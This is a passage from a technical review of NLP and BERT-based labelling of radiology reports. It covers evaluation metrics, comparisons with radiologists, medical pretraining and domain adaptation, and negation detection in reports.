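| Uncertain | 10 | 0.40 | 4 |
| Total | 410 | | 393 |

The weighted F1 is 393 / 410 = 0.96, although the labeller handles uncertain reports badly. If it never identified an uncertain report correctly, the weighted F1 would still be 0.95. The unweighted average of the three F1 scores is 0.78.

Weighting by frequency is useful for judging how well the labeller does on a typical mention of the finding. It is less useful to a hospital looking for patients whose possible pneumonia needs a second look, because those patients are in the smallest group, which affects the weighted average least. The hospital needs the separate F1 for "uncertain" and the number of reports used to calculate it.

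### When BERT beats the radiologists

In some studies, BERT scores well above human readers. Elbatarny, Do and colleagues (2023), in *Applying Natural Language Processing to Single-Report Prediction of Metastatic Disease Response*, trained BERT to judge from the impression of a CT report how a patient's cancer had changed since the last scan. They used OR-RADS, a scheme from the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center with five steps from "decreased" to "increased", plus "equivocal" for possible but uncertain progression and "mixed" for disease that has grown in one place and shrunk in another. The data were 3,503 impressions from the same hospital. Three radiologists divided the 350 test reports between them, so each report had one human reader.

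| Task | BERT accuracy | Radiologists' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Choose one of seven categories | 96.3% | 74.9% |
| "Decreased", yes or no | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| "Increased", yes or no | 98.9% | 90.9% |

On the "decreased" task, BERT made 7 errors and the radiologists made 26. A program that always answered "no" would have scored 81.4%, so both accuracy figures overstate how well BERT and the radiologists found the reports marked "decreased". BERT found 59 of these 65 reports, and the radiologists found 53.

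The reference label was the category that the reporting radiologist, who had seen the images, chose when writing up the scan. The three readers worked from the text later, apparently with only the impression. BERT was also given only the impression, but it had been trained on 2,802 examples of how radiologists at this hospital used the categories. The results show that BERT reproduced the reporting radiologists' choices better than three of their colleagues did, but not that it judges a patient's response to treatment better than a radiologist.

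Most of the human "errors" look like disagreements about the boundaries between categories. In the seven-category task, the readers differed from the reference on 88 reports. In 32 of these they chose a neighbouring step, such as "slightly decreased" for "decreased", and another 49 involved the equivocal or mixed category. Only three answers changed a decrease to an increase, and none did the reverse. Elbatarny and colleagues suggest that tiredness was one cause, and that radiologists may have started using the new categories differently over time, in which case the readers were applying a later convention than the one in the reference.

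In the yes-or-no comparison, the radiologists' error counts exactly match those obtained by converting their seven-category answers to yes or no. They therefore probably never answered the yes-or-no question separately, whereas BERT was trained separately for it. This hardly affects the gap between BERT and the radiologists, because BERT's seven-category answers contain 6 errors when converted the same way.

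Elbatarny and colleagues compare their result with an earlier study that used different response categories. In that study, a radiologist also scored about 74%, but BERT scored only 67% to 71%. Elbatarny and colleagues attribute the improvement to the clearer OR-RADS categories. Another likely reason is that the earlier team trained its model on structured reports and tested it on free text, so the model had less chance to learn the habits of the people who labelled the test reports.

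### Agreement and the findings nobody mentions

Researchers often report how closely two labellers, whether doctors or programs, agree. Raw agreement can mislead because most reports don't mention most findings. Suppose labellers A and B read 1,000 reports for fractures, and each marks 10 as positive, with no report marked by both. They agree on 98% of the reports, even though they never agree that a report mentions a fracture.

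| | B: fracture | B: no fracture |
|---|---|---|
| A: fracture | 20 | 10 |
| A: no fracture | 10 | 960 |

They agree on 98% of all reports, but on only half of the 40 reports in which at least one of them marked a fracture.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two labellers would reach by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if each labeller assigned labels at random, at their usual rates. A and B each mark a fracture in 3% of reports, so p_e = 0.03² + 0.97² = 0.942, and kappa is (0.980 − 0.942) / (1 − 0.942) = 0.66. If we add 9,000 reports in which neither marks a fracture, raw agreement rises to 99.8% but kappa rises only to 0.67.

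Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more readers. It uses the share of reader pairs who agree on each report. If two of three readers mark a mass and the third doesn't, one pair in three agrees. The average of these shares replaces p_o, and p_e comes from how often the readers as a group use each label. In the study by Wood and colleagues, Fleiss' kappa before any discussion was 0.94 for white matter inflammation and 0.79 for atrophy. They defined atrophy as a loss of brain volume beyond what the patient's age would explain, which requires more judgement.

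Other measures handle unmentioned findings differently. *Inter- and Intra-Observer Agreement When Using a Diagnostic Labeling Scheme*, which covers six radiologists annotating 100 chest X-rays, uses a version of kappa called PABAK. For two labels, PABAK equals 2p_o − 1, which treats chance agreement as always 50%. In the fracture example it would be 0.96, again inflated by the reports without fractures. The study also gives positive agreement, which is calculated in the same way as F1. This would be 0.67 in the example, and adding more reports without fractures wouldn't change it.

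Accuracy has the same problem as raw agreement. In the pulmonary embolism study, the radiologists reached 99.5% accuracy and the rule-based extractor 98.5%, which makes them look almost equal, but their F1 scores were 0.92 and 0.81.

Agreement between two programs depends on whether it is counted per finding or per report, and on which reports are included. In *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports*, Cheng, Wen and Lu (2026) used a set of rules and a generative language model from Mistral to label nine findings in a public collection of chest X-ray reports. The two programs agreed on 91.5% to 99.8% of reports for individual findings, but on all nine findings in only 74.8% of reports. Some of this drop is expected, since nine independent findings with 97% agreement each would all match in 76% of reports. Among the 914 reports that describe at least one finding as present or uncertain,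 the programs agreed on all nine in only 53.7%, because this group excludes the easier reports, which have no positive or uncertain findings.

Even 53.7% may overstate the agreement between the two programs. Cheng and colleagues merged "negative" and "blank", so they didn't count disagreements over whether the radiologist had denied a finding or left it out. They also instructed the language model to follow the rule-based program's conventions. They didn't check either program against a clinician.

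They then used agreement between the two programs to select reports for their main test of RAD-LINTER, a program that checks a report against an image classifier's scores. RAD-LINTER scored 98.5% on the selected reports and 93.4% on a second, unfiltered set. The sets differ in other ways, including more hedged wording in the second, but a drop is to be expected if the filter removes difficult reports.

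### An average of 28 studies

In *Performance of Natural Language Processing Model in Extracting Information* (2025), Yang, Jiang and colleagues pooled 28 studies that extracted information from free-text radiology reports. The studies covered 51,187 reports and 421,692 extracted items. Pooled sensitivity was 91% (95% interval 87% to 93%) and pooled specificity was 96% (93% to 97%).

These are averages of very different results. Yang and colleagues report an I² of 100%, meaning that chance accounts for practically none of the variation between studies. Model type, language, type of scan and the other characteristics they tested explained almost none of it either. Only the number of body regions made a clear difference. Systems that dealt with one region had a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 97%, compared with 89% and 91% for systems that dealt with several. A hospital therefore can't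 assume that its own labeller will perform close to the pooled values.

The averages are also probably too high. When a study compared several models, Yang and colleagues included only the one its authors judged best. Choosing a model after seeing the scores favours models that did well on that test set by chance. Two of the 28 studies also had a high risk of bias because they didn't clearly define their reference standard, and the risk was unclear for 20 more because they didn't report how well their annotators agreed.

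The meta-analysis gives little information about BERT in particular because it groups BERT-type models with generative models such as GPT-4. The 13 studies in this group had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97%, compared with 88% and 96% for 15 studies of rules and older machine-learning methods. The difference in overall performance was not statistically significant (p = 0.06). These figures also need caution because the published table gives the same values, including the intervals, for the 21 English-only studies, so one of the two rows is probably a copying error.

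### Why the same labeller does worse on rare findings

People who use the labels usually care most about precision, which falls as a finding becomes rarer, as the NegEx counts showed. It can be worked out from prevalence, the share of reports in which the finding is truly present:

precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)).

With the pooled sensitivity of 91% and specificity of 96%, 10,000 reports would give the following results.

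| | Prevalence 2% | Prevalence 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Reports with the finding | 200 | 4,000 |
| Correctly marked positive | 182 | 3,640 |
| Missed | 18 | 360 |
| Wrongly marked positive | 392 | 240 |
| Share of positive labels that are right | 32% | 94% |

These prevalences are realistic, since they are close to the shares of Stanford reports labelled positive for pneumonia and pleural effusion. A researcher who used such a labeller to collect pneumonia cases would get about two false cases for every true one. Precision is also sensitive to small changes in specificity. At 2% prevalence, it rises from 21% to 38% as specificity goes from 93% to 97%, the ends of the pooled interval. For 90% of positive labels to be correct, specificity would have to be 99.8%.

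The calculation assumes that specificity is the same for every finding, which is unlikely. Reports without a finding include those that deny it, those that hedge and those that never mention it, and the last group is by far the easiest to label. In the Stanford labels, 168,055 reports don't mention pneumonia and only 17,758 deny it or hedge. A labeller could get every report in the first group right, wrongly mark 42% of the second group as positive, and still have a specificity of 96%. For a finding that radiologists deny very often, such as pneumothorax, the same weakness would lower specificity much further.

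Evaluators sometimes build test sets in which a finding is far more common than in practice. Wood and colleagues made about half of the scans in each of their specialised image tests positive to compare categories fairly. On such a set, a labeller with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a precision of 90%. In their report collection, about one report in eight described an acute stroke, and at that rate the same labeller's precision would be 56%. A balanced test set inflates F1 in the same way. None of these measures covers calibration, which is whether a labeller's predicted probabilities match how often it is right.

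### How much outsiders can check

An independent team can settle many of these doubts by running the labeller on its own reports, but most published studies have made that difficult. *The reporting quality of natural language processing studies* (Davidson, Poon and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 164 studies of radiology reports from 2015 to 2019 and found that code was available for 9.1% and data for 8.5%. Of the 139 studies it assessed for external validation, only 15 (10.8%) reported any. The companion review by Casey and colleagues, which covers the same 164 studies, counts only 10, so the figure depends somewhat on who is judging.

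Many studies also omitted basic facts about the reference standard. Of the 110 studies that described a set of human-labelled reports, 67 reported how well the annotators agreed. Fewer than half of all the studies reported how they had sampled their radiology reports, although a sample of unusually clear reports would raise any score. About half reported precision, and about half reported recall.

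External validation may have become more common since then. In the meta-analysis by Yang and colleagues, 8 of the 28 studies (29%) had it. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the meta-analysis excluded studies that reported too little to reconstruct a table of right and wrong answers, and these were probably less careful. The externally validated studies scored about as well as the rest, with 91% sensitivity and 95% specificity. This is weak evidence that labellers transfer well between hospitals, because it comes from comparing different models on different tasks, not from testing the same model at its own hospital and at another.

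To check a published accuracy figure for a generative model, an outsider also needs the exact model version and the prompt. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* (Suh, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) examined 246 radiology studies published between late 2022 and the end of 2024, over a third of them about radiology reports. Only 27.6% of the 246 gave the exact version, and 41.1% gave the full prompt. The share giving the full prompt fell from 51.6% to 30.3% after a reporting checklist for such studies came out in July 2024.

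## Does pretraining on biomedical or clinical text improve labelling?

Pretraining on medical text helps most when a team has few labelled reports and does no further pretraining. Plain BERT does about as well as the medical models when the team has many labelled reports, or when it continues pretraining with masked language modelling on the kind of report it wants to label. Only a few studies have compared the models directly, and their results partly conflict.

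### The medical models

Most developers of medical BERT models take an already trained model and continue masked language modelling on medical text, which is called domain adaptation. Others start from random weights and train only on specialist text. The table below draws on *Impact of hospital-specific domain adaptation on BERT-based models to classify neuroradiology reports* (Agarwal, Wood and colleagues, 2025) and, for BlueBERT, on *Transfer Learning in Biomedical Natural Language Processing* (Peng, Yan and Lu, 2019). PubMed is a database of biomedical research papers, and MIMIC-III is a public database of intensive care patients' records.

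| Model | Started from | Text used for its own pretraining | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Random weights | Wikipedia and books, 3.3 billion words | Its own |
| RoBERTa | Random weights | Wikipedia, books, news and web pages, 160 GB | Its own |
| BioBERT | BERT | PubMed abstracts, 4.5 billion words; some versions add full papers | BERT's |
| ClinicalBERT | BioBERT | MIMIC-III notes, 0.5 billion words | BERT's |
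| BlueBERT | BERT | PubMed abstracts, over 4 billion words, and MIMIC-III notes, over 0.5 billion | BERT's |
| SciBERT | Random weights | Biomedical and computer science papers, 3.2 billion words | Its own |
| PubMedBERT | Random weights | PubMed papers, 3.1 billion words | Its own |
| RadBERT (San Diego) | RoBERTa | 4.42 million radiology reports | RoBERTa's |
| RadBERT (Stanford) | BioBERT | 4.05 million radiology reports | BERT's |

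Two of these names, RadBERT and ClinicalBERT, each refer to two different models. The two RadBERTs come from different universities and were built from different starting models. The two ClinicalBERTs both date from April 2019 and were trained on MIMIC-III notes. The one in the table comes from *Publicly Available Clinical BERT Embeddings* (Alsentzer, Murphy and colleagues, 2019), and developers usually download it as Bio_ClinicalBERT. Huang, Altosaar and Ranganath (2019) built the other, described in *ClinicalBERT*, to predict whether a patient would return to hospital within 30 days.

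### Why the vocabulary matters

Developers fix a model's vocabulary before pretraining starts. As Gu, Tinn and colleagues (2020) explain in *Domain-Specific Language Model Pretraining for Biomedical Natural Language Processing*, the usual algorithm starts with single characters and joins pieces that often occur together until the vocabulary reaches a set size. A vocabulary built from Wikipedia and novels leaves out many medical words. BERT splits "lymphoma" into l-ym-ph-oma and the drug name "naloxone" into na-lo-xon-e, while PubMedBERT keeps both whole. BioBERT and BlueBERT keep the vocabulary of the model they started from, so further pretraining can't add the missing words.

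The model can still process a word that has been split, since attention can combine the fragments. But it has to learn what each combination means, and Gu and colleagues argue that this uses up capacity and training that could be used for other things.

Pretraining on medical text can change how a model splits radiology terms. Wataya, Miura and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of natural language processing algorithms*, trained models to grade 3,728 head CT reports from Osaka University Hospital on a five-step scale of importance, from "no findings" to "examination or therapy". One BERT model had been pretrained on Japanese Wikipedia and another on medical records from a Tokyo hospital. The general model split the word for "hematoma" (a collection of blood) in two, while the medical model kept it whole. The medical model had a smaller vocabulary, with 25,000 entries against 32,768, so the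 difference came from which words the vocabulary contained.

Wataya and colleagues trained each model five times on different portions of the data and tested every version on the same 746 reports.

| | General BERT | Medical BERT | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.816 | 0.843 | 0.056 |
| F1, averaged over the five grades | 0.729 | 0.783 | 0.032 |
| F1 for the most urgent grade | 0.438 | 0.595 | 0.008 |

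The difference in accuracy between the medical and general models was not statistically significant. For the most urgent grade, every run of the medical model scored higher than every run of the general model, which gives the lowest p-value possible for this test with five runs per model. But only about 48 test reports had that grade, and the test doesn't account for chance in which reports were included. Medical pretraining also made no difference on reports whose grade the annotating radiologists disagreed on, where both models were right about half the time.

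The Japanese models differ in their pretraining text as well as their vocabulary, so either could explain the gain. Warr, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Specialised or Generic?*, came closer to isolating the effect of vocabulary. They trained small generative models of the same design to write a report's conclusion from its findings section, using a general vocabulary (GPT-2's), one built from PubMed abstracts, or one built from the target reports. The general vocabulary splits "bronchovasculature" into seven pieces, the PubMed one into two, and the report-based one keeps it whole. Warr and colleagues scored the models by running automatic labellers on the generated and real conclusions and calculating F1 from the two sets of labels, averaged over all findings.

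| Vocabulary | Chest X-ray, no pretraining | Chest X-ray, pretrained on PubMed | Chest CT, no pretraining | Chest CT, pretrained on PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.399 | 0.417 | 0.402 | 0.568 |
| PubMed | 0.480 | 0.518 | 0.458 | 0.540 |
| Target reports | 0.514 | 0.521 | 0.477 | 0.564 |

Without pretraining, the general vocabulary did worst on both kinds of report. Pretraining closed the gap completely for CT, presumably because the models had learned what the word fragments mean in combination, but hardly narrowed it for X-rays. The results suggest that enough pretraining can sometimes make up for an unsuitable vocabulary, but they are only a rough guide to how a BERT labeller would behave, because these models generate text and were trained with different batch sizes.

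### CheXbert's conflicting results

The best-known comparison on radiology labels produced confusing results. While developing CheXbert, Smit and colleagues fine-tuned four models in the same way on 750 Stanford reports labelled by radiologists, without any automatic labels, and tested them on the 687 Boston reports.

| Starting model | F1 (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| BioBERT | 0.616 (0.587–0.639) |
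| ClinicalBERT | 0.677 (0.651–0.699) |
| BERT | 0.705 (0.680–0.725) |
| BlueBERT | 0.741 (0.714–0.763) |

Two of the three medical models did worse than plain BERT. BioBERT's deficit is too large to be explained by the choice of test reports, but the intervals for ClinicalBERT and BlueBERT both overlap with BERT's.

Smit and colleagues suggest that BioBERT and ClinicalBERT may have performed worse because their vocabulary, sequence length and other settings differ from BlueBERT's, which follow the original BERT. The vocabulary explanation is doubtful because all four models use a vocabulary built from Wikipedia and books, though their word lists could still differ if some keep capital letters and others convert everything to lower case. Sequence length doesn't fit the results well either. Alsentzer and colleagues trained ClinicalBERT on stretches of at most 128 tokens, well short of BERT's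 limit of 512, yet it beat BioBERT, the model it was built on.

The shared fine-tuning settings may also have suited some models better than others, which the intervals don't account for. BioBERT beat plain BERT on brain MRI reports in the study by Agarwal and colleagues, so it is not a poor starting point in general. The 2020 result is therefore weak evidence against biomedical pretraining, though it does show that such pretraining doesn't guarantee better labelling.

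### Notes from the test hospital

BlueBERT and ClinicalBERT had an advantage over BERT and BioBERT on this test because they had already trained on text from the hospital that supplied the test reports. That text came from MIMIC-III, which covers intensive care patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center from 2001 to 2012 and includes free-text imaging reports (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016, *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database*). The test reports come from MIMIC-CXR, which covers emergency patients at the same hospital from 2011 to 2016 (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019, *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*).

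The test still counts as external validation in the usual sense, because none of the labelled training examples came from Beth Israel. But BlueBERT was pretrained to predict hidden words in that hospital's notes, so it had already learned the hospital's typical phrasing. The pretraining notes and the test reports also overlap in 2011 and 2012, so a patient who went from the emergency department to intensive care in those years could have the same X-ray report in both. Neither database's description gives the number of such cases.

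Some of BlueBERT's lead over BERT may therefore disappear at another hospital. ClinicalBERT's lead of 0.061 over BioBERT may also shrink, because the main difference between those two models is ClinicalBERT's pretraining on the Boston notes. But familiarity with the hospital can't fully explain the scores, since ClinicalBERT had it too and still scored below plain BERT.

Results in the BlueBERT paper hint that pretraining helps mainly with text similar to the text used for pretraining. Peng, Yan and Lu compared a version trained only on PubMed with one also trained on clinical notes from MIMIC-III. Adding the notes raised scores by about two points on three tests of clinical text, at least two of which use sentences from the MIMIC databases, but by only 0.3 points on sentence pairs from the Mayo Clinic. The tests involve different tasks, so this comparison is only suggestive. Adding the notes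 also lowered scores on four of six tests that use research papers, which is consistent with the same idea.

Alsentzer and colleagues trained ClinicalBERT on all the MIMIC-III notes, including some that appear in their own test sets. They judged the effect of this overlap negligible because the test sets are so small compared with MIMIC-III. Huang and colleagues avoided such overlap in their main experiments by keeping the test admissions out of pretraining.

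### Adapting to local reports

If familiarity with local text helps, a hospital could pretrain a model on its own archive without labelling any reports. Agarwal and colleagues at King's College London tested this on the task of classifying brain MRI reports as normal or abnormal. They used eight models, all those in the table of medical models above except BlueBERT.

The researchers made three variants of each model. The first had no further pretraining, the second continued masked language modelling on 108,726 unlabelled reports from King's College Hospital, and the third did so on 194,467 reports, which combined the King's reports with those from a second London trust, Guy's and St Thomas'. They then trained every variant on the labelling task using only labelled King's reports, with five runs per variant and 1,743 reports per run. They tested the variants on 545 other King's reports (internal)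 and 283 from Guy's and St Thomas' (external), none of which had appeared in the pretraining.

The table gives balanced accuracy in per cent, without adaptation and after adaptation on both hospitals' reports.

| Model | Internal: before | Internal: after | External: before | External: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 94.5 | 97.0 | 90.2 | 96.1 |
| RoBERTa | 94.5 | 97.0 | 90.3 | 95.7 |
| BioBERT | 95.9 | 97.1 | 91.3 | 94.6 |
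| SciBERT | 95.2 | 96.7 | 91.7 | 95.7 |
| ClinicalBERT | 95.4 | 97.4 | 91.6 | 95.4 |
| PubMedBERT | 95.7 | 96.8 | 92.6 | 95.9 |
| RadBERT (San Diego) | 96.3 | 97.1 | 93.6 | 95.9 |
| RadBERT (Stanford) | 95.2 | 97.1 | 92.8 | 95.0 |
| Mean | 95.3 | 97.0 | 91.8 | 95.5 |

After adaptation, every model improved on both tests, and the average error fell by more than a third internally and by nearly half externally. Before adaptation, the medical models beat the general ones, and the San Diego RadBERT scored highest on both tests. Afterward, the differences between models were no longer statistically significant, and plain BERT had the highest external score. The remaining spread of 1.5 points on the external test amounts to about four of its 283 reports.

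The results suggest that the type of report matters more than the hospital, although the paper calls its method "hospital-specific". Models adapted only on King's reports averaged 94.9% on the external test, achieving most of the improvement without any text from Guy's and St Thomas'. Adding that hospital's reports raised the average by only 0.6 points (95% interval −0.01 to 1.24), or about two test reports. In a further RoBERTa experiment, the number of reports explained most of the variation in performance, and it made no significant difference whether they came from one hospital or both. However, the two hospitals are specialist centres in the same city, so their reports may be unusually alike.

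### How much text and how many labels

Performance in that experiment rose with the logarithm of the number of unlabelled reports:

balanced accuracy ≈ a + b log n.

Each doubling of the number of reports therefore adds the same amount to accuracy, so going from 1,000 to 2,000 reports helps as much as going from 90,000 to 180,000. Even 1,000 reports appeared to help. This relationship held over the range tested, but it can't continue indefinitely because accuracy can't exceed 100%.

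Agarwal and colleagues used the same experiment to compare local text with general radiology text. The San Diego RadBERT is RoBERTa with further training on 4.42 million American reports of all kinds. According to the fitted line, RoBERTa needed only 5,633 King's reports to match it on the internal test and 12,267 on the external one. So for this task, one London brain MRI report helped as much as several hundred assorted American reports. The comparison doesn't show how much of that advantage comes from the body part, the type of scan or British reporting style.

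The benefit of adding labelled reports levelled off much sooner, at about 1,400 examples for RoBERTa adapted on both hospitals' reports. Two neuroradiologists spent six months labelling the reports for this study, whereas adapting a model on all 194,467 unlabelled reports took a median of 33 hours on one graphics processor. A team that already has 1,400 labels for a simple yes-or-no question would probably gain more from adapting a model on its unlabelled reports than from labelling more of them.

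### Seven types of abnormality

Deciding which abnormality a report describes was harder. For this task, the team had 684 labelled King's reports, 547 for training and 137 for testing, and no external test. The balanced accuracies below are averages of the eight models' published scores. The last column shows the approximate number of test reports with each abnormality.

| Abnormality | Before | After | Positive test reports |
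|---|---|---|---|
| White matter inflammation | 87.6% | 90.4% | 35 |
| Mass | 81.4% | 85.5% | 27 |
| Atrophy | 91.6% | 94.0% | 45 |
| Vascular | 65.8% | 74.9% | 9 |
| Acute stroke | 89.2% | 98.7% | 5 |
| Small vessel disease | 79.8% | 91.8% | 22 |
| Encephalomalacia | 88.8% | 93.6% | 22 |

Adaptation helped in every category, but vascular abnormalities and masses remained difficult. Agarwal and colleagues suggest this is because each of these categories combines quite different diseases. They also doubt that 547 training reports were enough for the models to reach their best performance.

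Some of these figures rest on little data. The test set has only five acute strokes, so missing one lowers balanced accuracy by 10 points. A score of 98.7% therefore isn't good evidence that the models would catch nearly every stroke in practice. To use such a labeller for strokes, a hospital would need to test it on many more cases.

### What a simple word count and Llama achieved

The team also trained a baseline bag-of-words model, which counts the words in a report and ignores their order. It reached 92.6% internally and 92.3% at the second hospital, where it performed as well as the average BERT model without adaptation.

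This result limits what we can conclude about labelling findings from the main comparison. A bag-of-words model doesn't represent which finding a "no" applies to, so a task on which it scores 92% depends mostly on which words appear. Many abnormal reports presumably contain words that are rare in normal ones. The gains from adaptation on this task may not carry over to assertion status, which depends on which findings are negated.

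The team also gave generative models written criteria and six worked examples. Of these, Meta's Llama 3.0 with 70 billion parameters scored highest internally, at 97.1%, matching the adapted BERT models. Externally, it scored 94.0%, against an average of 95.5% for the BERT models adapted on both hospitals' reports, a gap of about four reports. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 93.5% internally and 90.0% externally. These Llama models date from 2024, so the comparison is weak evidence about current generative models.

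The larger Llama needed eight high-end graphics processors, while the BERT models ran on one. Small changes to the wording of its prompt lowered its score by up to 2.3 points on validation reports, more than the average internal gain from adaptation. However, BERT needed well over a thousand labelled reports for training. A team using Llama needs far fewer to get it working, but still needs some to check its answers.

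### Results from 2026

A newer comparison also found little difference between general and medical models. In *Transformer-Based Clinical Annotation of Lung Cancer Reports*, Yahyaoui, Dergaa and colleagues (2026) trained four models to mark the entities in RadGraph, a dataset of chest X-ray reports with word-level annotations. RoBERTa had an F1 of 0.873, ClinicalBERT 0.868 and BERT 0.857. The test set had 60 reports and they trained each model only once, so the differences are too small to rank these three. The BERT model was multilingual, which makes its close result more surprising. Only CamemBERT, which was pretrained on French, did clearly worse, with an F1 of 0.682 on these English reports.

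The same team then annotated 200 French-language lung cancer reports from a Tunisian hospital. The models had to mark three kinds of passage: the patient's clinical background, the scanning technique and the cancer stage. The table gives F1 for the five models on the final test set.

| Model | Pretraining | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| DrBERT | French, biomedical | 0.824 |
| Multilingual BERT | Many languages, general | 0.816 |
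| RoBERTa | English, general | 0.791 |
| CamemBERT | French, general | 0.788 |
| ClinicalBERT | English, clinical | 0.775 |

Yahyaoui and colleagues conclude that biomedical pretraining in the target language is a key factor in performance. Their results support this only weakly, because DrBERT led multilingual BERT by 0.008 and trailed it in cross-validation, 0.832 to 0.843. The task also provides little evidence about labelling findings, because the team did not annotate the findings section.

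*Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports* (Warr, Anthony and colleagues, 2026) provides much stronger evidence for masked language modelling itself. The models were trained to detect whether the conclusion of a cancer scan report agreed with its findings section. The researchers created the errors artificially, for example by changing "left" to "right" or swapping in another patient's conclusion. They trained small BERT models from random weights on about 25,000 Oxford reports, with a vocabulary built from the same reports. With that vocabulary, an average report took 223 tokens, compared with 286 for a general vocabulary.

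The ablation, in which the researchers added the training steps one at a time, gave these balanced accuracies for a six-layer model.

| Training | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Labelled examples only | 56.5% |
| With masked language modelling first | 93.7% |
| With an extra step on matched and mismatched conclusions | 94.4% |

Without pretraining, the model did barely better than chance. A 12-layer version did no better than chance because it marked every report as wrong. Nearly all of the improvement came from pretraining with masked language modelling on the hospital's own reports.

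However, the baseline had random weights, and the experiment did not include a BERT model pretrained on general text. It therefore shows that a model needs some kind of pretraining, but not that radiology text is better for this than Wikipedia. The artificial errors also may not resemble real ones. The researchers found seven test reports that doctors had later corrected. Their best BERT model detected all four left–right errors in these reports, but not the two typing errors or the one missing negation.

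### When the choice of model matters

The starting model seems to matter less when there are more labelled reports. With only the 750 radiologist-labelled reports, starting from BlueBERT instead of BERT raised CheXbert's F1 by 0.036, or by 0.041 when Smit and colleagues added backtranslation. Once the model had also trained on about 162,000 automatically labelled reports, the gain was only 0.003. BlueBERT's pretraining on clinical notes from Boston therefore contributed almost nothing to CheXbert's final score.

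The London study shows a similar pattern. On the seven-category task, which had few labels, the eight unadapted models ranged from 78.6% for BERT to 87.5% for BioBERT, averaging the seven published scores for each. After adaptation, all eight scored between 88.9% and 90.8%. BioBERT was the best unadapted model on this task but the worst in the CheXbert comparison, so published rankings are a poor guide. A team that can't adapt a model should compare several, including plain BERT, on its own labelled reports.

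A hospital with thousands of unlabelled reports of the right type can start with almost any of these models in the right language, because adapting the model to those reports is likely to matter more than which one it picks. The pretraining language deserves more attention than whether the model was pretrained on medical text, as CamemBERT's result on English reports shows.

*The Word and the Way* (2026) describes three German medical models with the same architecture but different starting points. One continues training from a general German model, one starts from random weights with that model's vocabulary, and one starts from random weights with a new medical vocabulary. Comparing the three can separate the effect of the vocabulary from that of the starting weights, which the English comparisons above could not do. Those comparisons also predate or leave out clinical versions of ModernBERT,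 a 2024 redesign of BERT that accepts much longer texts.

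## How often do the models misread negation?

BERT-type models seldom misread negation when fine-tuned on reports from the same hospital, but they can fail badly on text unlike their training examples. In two studies at Chi Mei Hospital in Taiwan, the best models made roughly one to three mistakes per hundred reports when deciding whether the radiologist had said that a finding, such as a fracture or tumour, was absent. A negation model trained on other text did much worse on the same reports.

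### How radiologists write "no"

Chi Mei hospital's information system highlights important diagnoses in radiology reports so that doctors don't overlook them. Highlighting a word doesn't help if it follows "no evidence of", so Weng, Liu and Chen (2023), in *Deep Learning Approach for Negation and Speculation Detection*, set out to filter out such words. They collected 6,000 English-language reports from the hospital's three branches, covering X-ray, CT, MRI, ultrasound and a few other examinations. They selected them by searching for 12 alert keywords, including "fracture", "tumor" and "pneumothorax", so the collection is not a random sample of the hospital's radiology reports.

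A radiologist labeled every passage that denied a finding and gave the same label to speculation unrelated to an abnormal finding, because neither should trigger an alert. Weng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection*, later revised the labels and counted 19,465 passages with this label.

| Type | Example | Passages | Share |
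|---|---|---|---|
| Sentential (a separate negating word) | "No evidence of aortic dissection" | 16,362 | 84.06% |
| Symbolic (a sign or abbreviation) | "Metastasis (−)" | 2,770 | 14.23% |
| Morphological (a prefix) | "Nontumoral lesion" | 135 | 0.69% |
| Irrelevant speculation | "Suggest MRI to exclude hyperacute infarct", after a denial of infarct | 198 | 1.02% |

Most negated passages are easy to spot. In the 2023 count, 95% of the sentential negations began with "no", "without", "not" or "none". It is harder to work out the negation's scope, meaning which words it applies to.

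Symbols cause a different problem because their position varies. The sign comes after the finding in "Metastasis (−)" but before it in "(−) fatty liver and (+) portal vein thrombosis". A program that attaches each sign to the wrong finding will reverse the meaning. Chi Mei's radiologists also write "Thrombosis: No" and "- lung - bone". The hyphens in the second example are minus signs but could easily be mistaken for bullet points.

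The "irrelevant speculation" label depends on what the hospital wants from its alerts. Weng and colleagues gave it to "Liver tumor cannot be excluded by noncontrast CT", which describes a limit of the scan, but not to "Rt cerebellum acute infarct cannot be ruled out", which may refer to something the radiologist saw. Both sentences would normally count as uncertain under the CheXpert labels, so scores from Chi Mei aren't directly comparable with scores for a labeller such as CheXbert.

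Of 11,480 mentions of the alert keywords, 4,529 (39.45%) were part of a denial or irrelevant speculation. The share was 76% for pneumothorax, 46% for fracture, 38% for tumour and 24% for metastasis. A system that highlighted every mention would therefore raise a false alarm about two times in five.

### Sentences that defeat the rules

In "no change of tumor", the "no" applies only to the change, so the patient has a tumor, but NegEx can mark the tumor as absent. In long lists that follow a single "no", NegEx marks later findings as present when they are absent, because they fall outside its five-word window.

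Other sentences deny a finding without the usual negating words, or use a double negative that leaves it uncertain whether the finding is present. Smit and colleagues list examples from the Boston test reports that CheXbert labelled correctly but the rule-based CheXpert labeller did not.

| Wording | Category | Rules | CheXbert (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Interval removal of PICC lines" | Support devices | Positive | Negative |
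| "Heart size is slightly larger but still within normal range" | Cardiomegaly | Positive | Negative |
| "pneumonia is completely resolved" | Pneumonia | Positive | Negative |
| "emphysema rather than representing a pneumothorax" | Pneumothorax | Positive | Negative |
| "No findings concerning for pulmonary edema or pneumonia" | Oedema | Uncertain | Negative |
| "consolidation would be impossible to exclude" | Consolidation | Positive | Uncertain |
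| "Unchanged size and aspect of the cardiac silhouette" | Cardiomegaly | Positive | Uncertain |

The last example resembles "no change of tumor". The heart looks the same as before, but the reader can't tell from the sentence whether it was enlarged then. "No change of tumor", by contrast, implies that there is a tumor.

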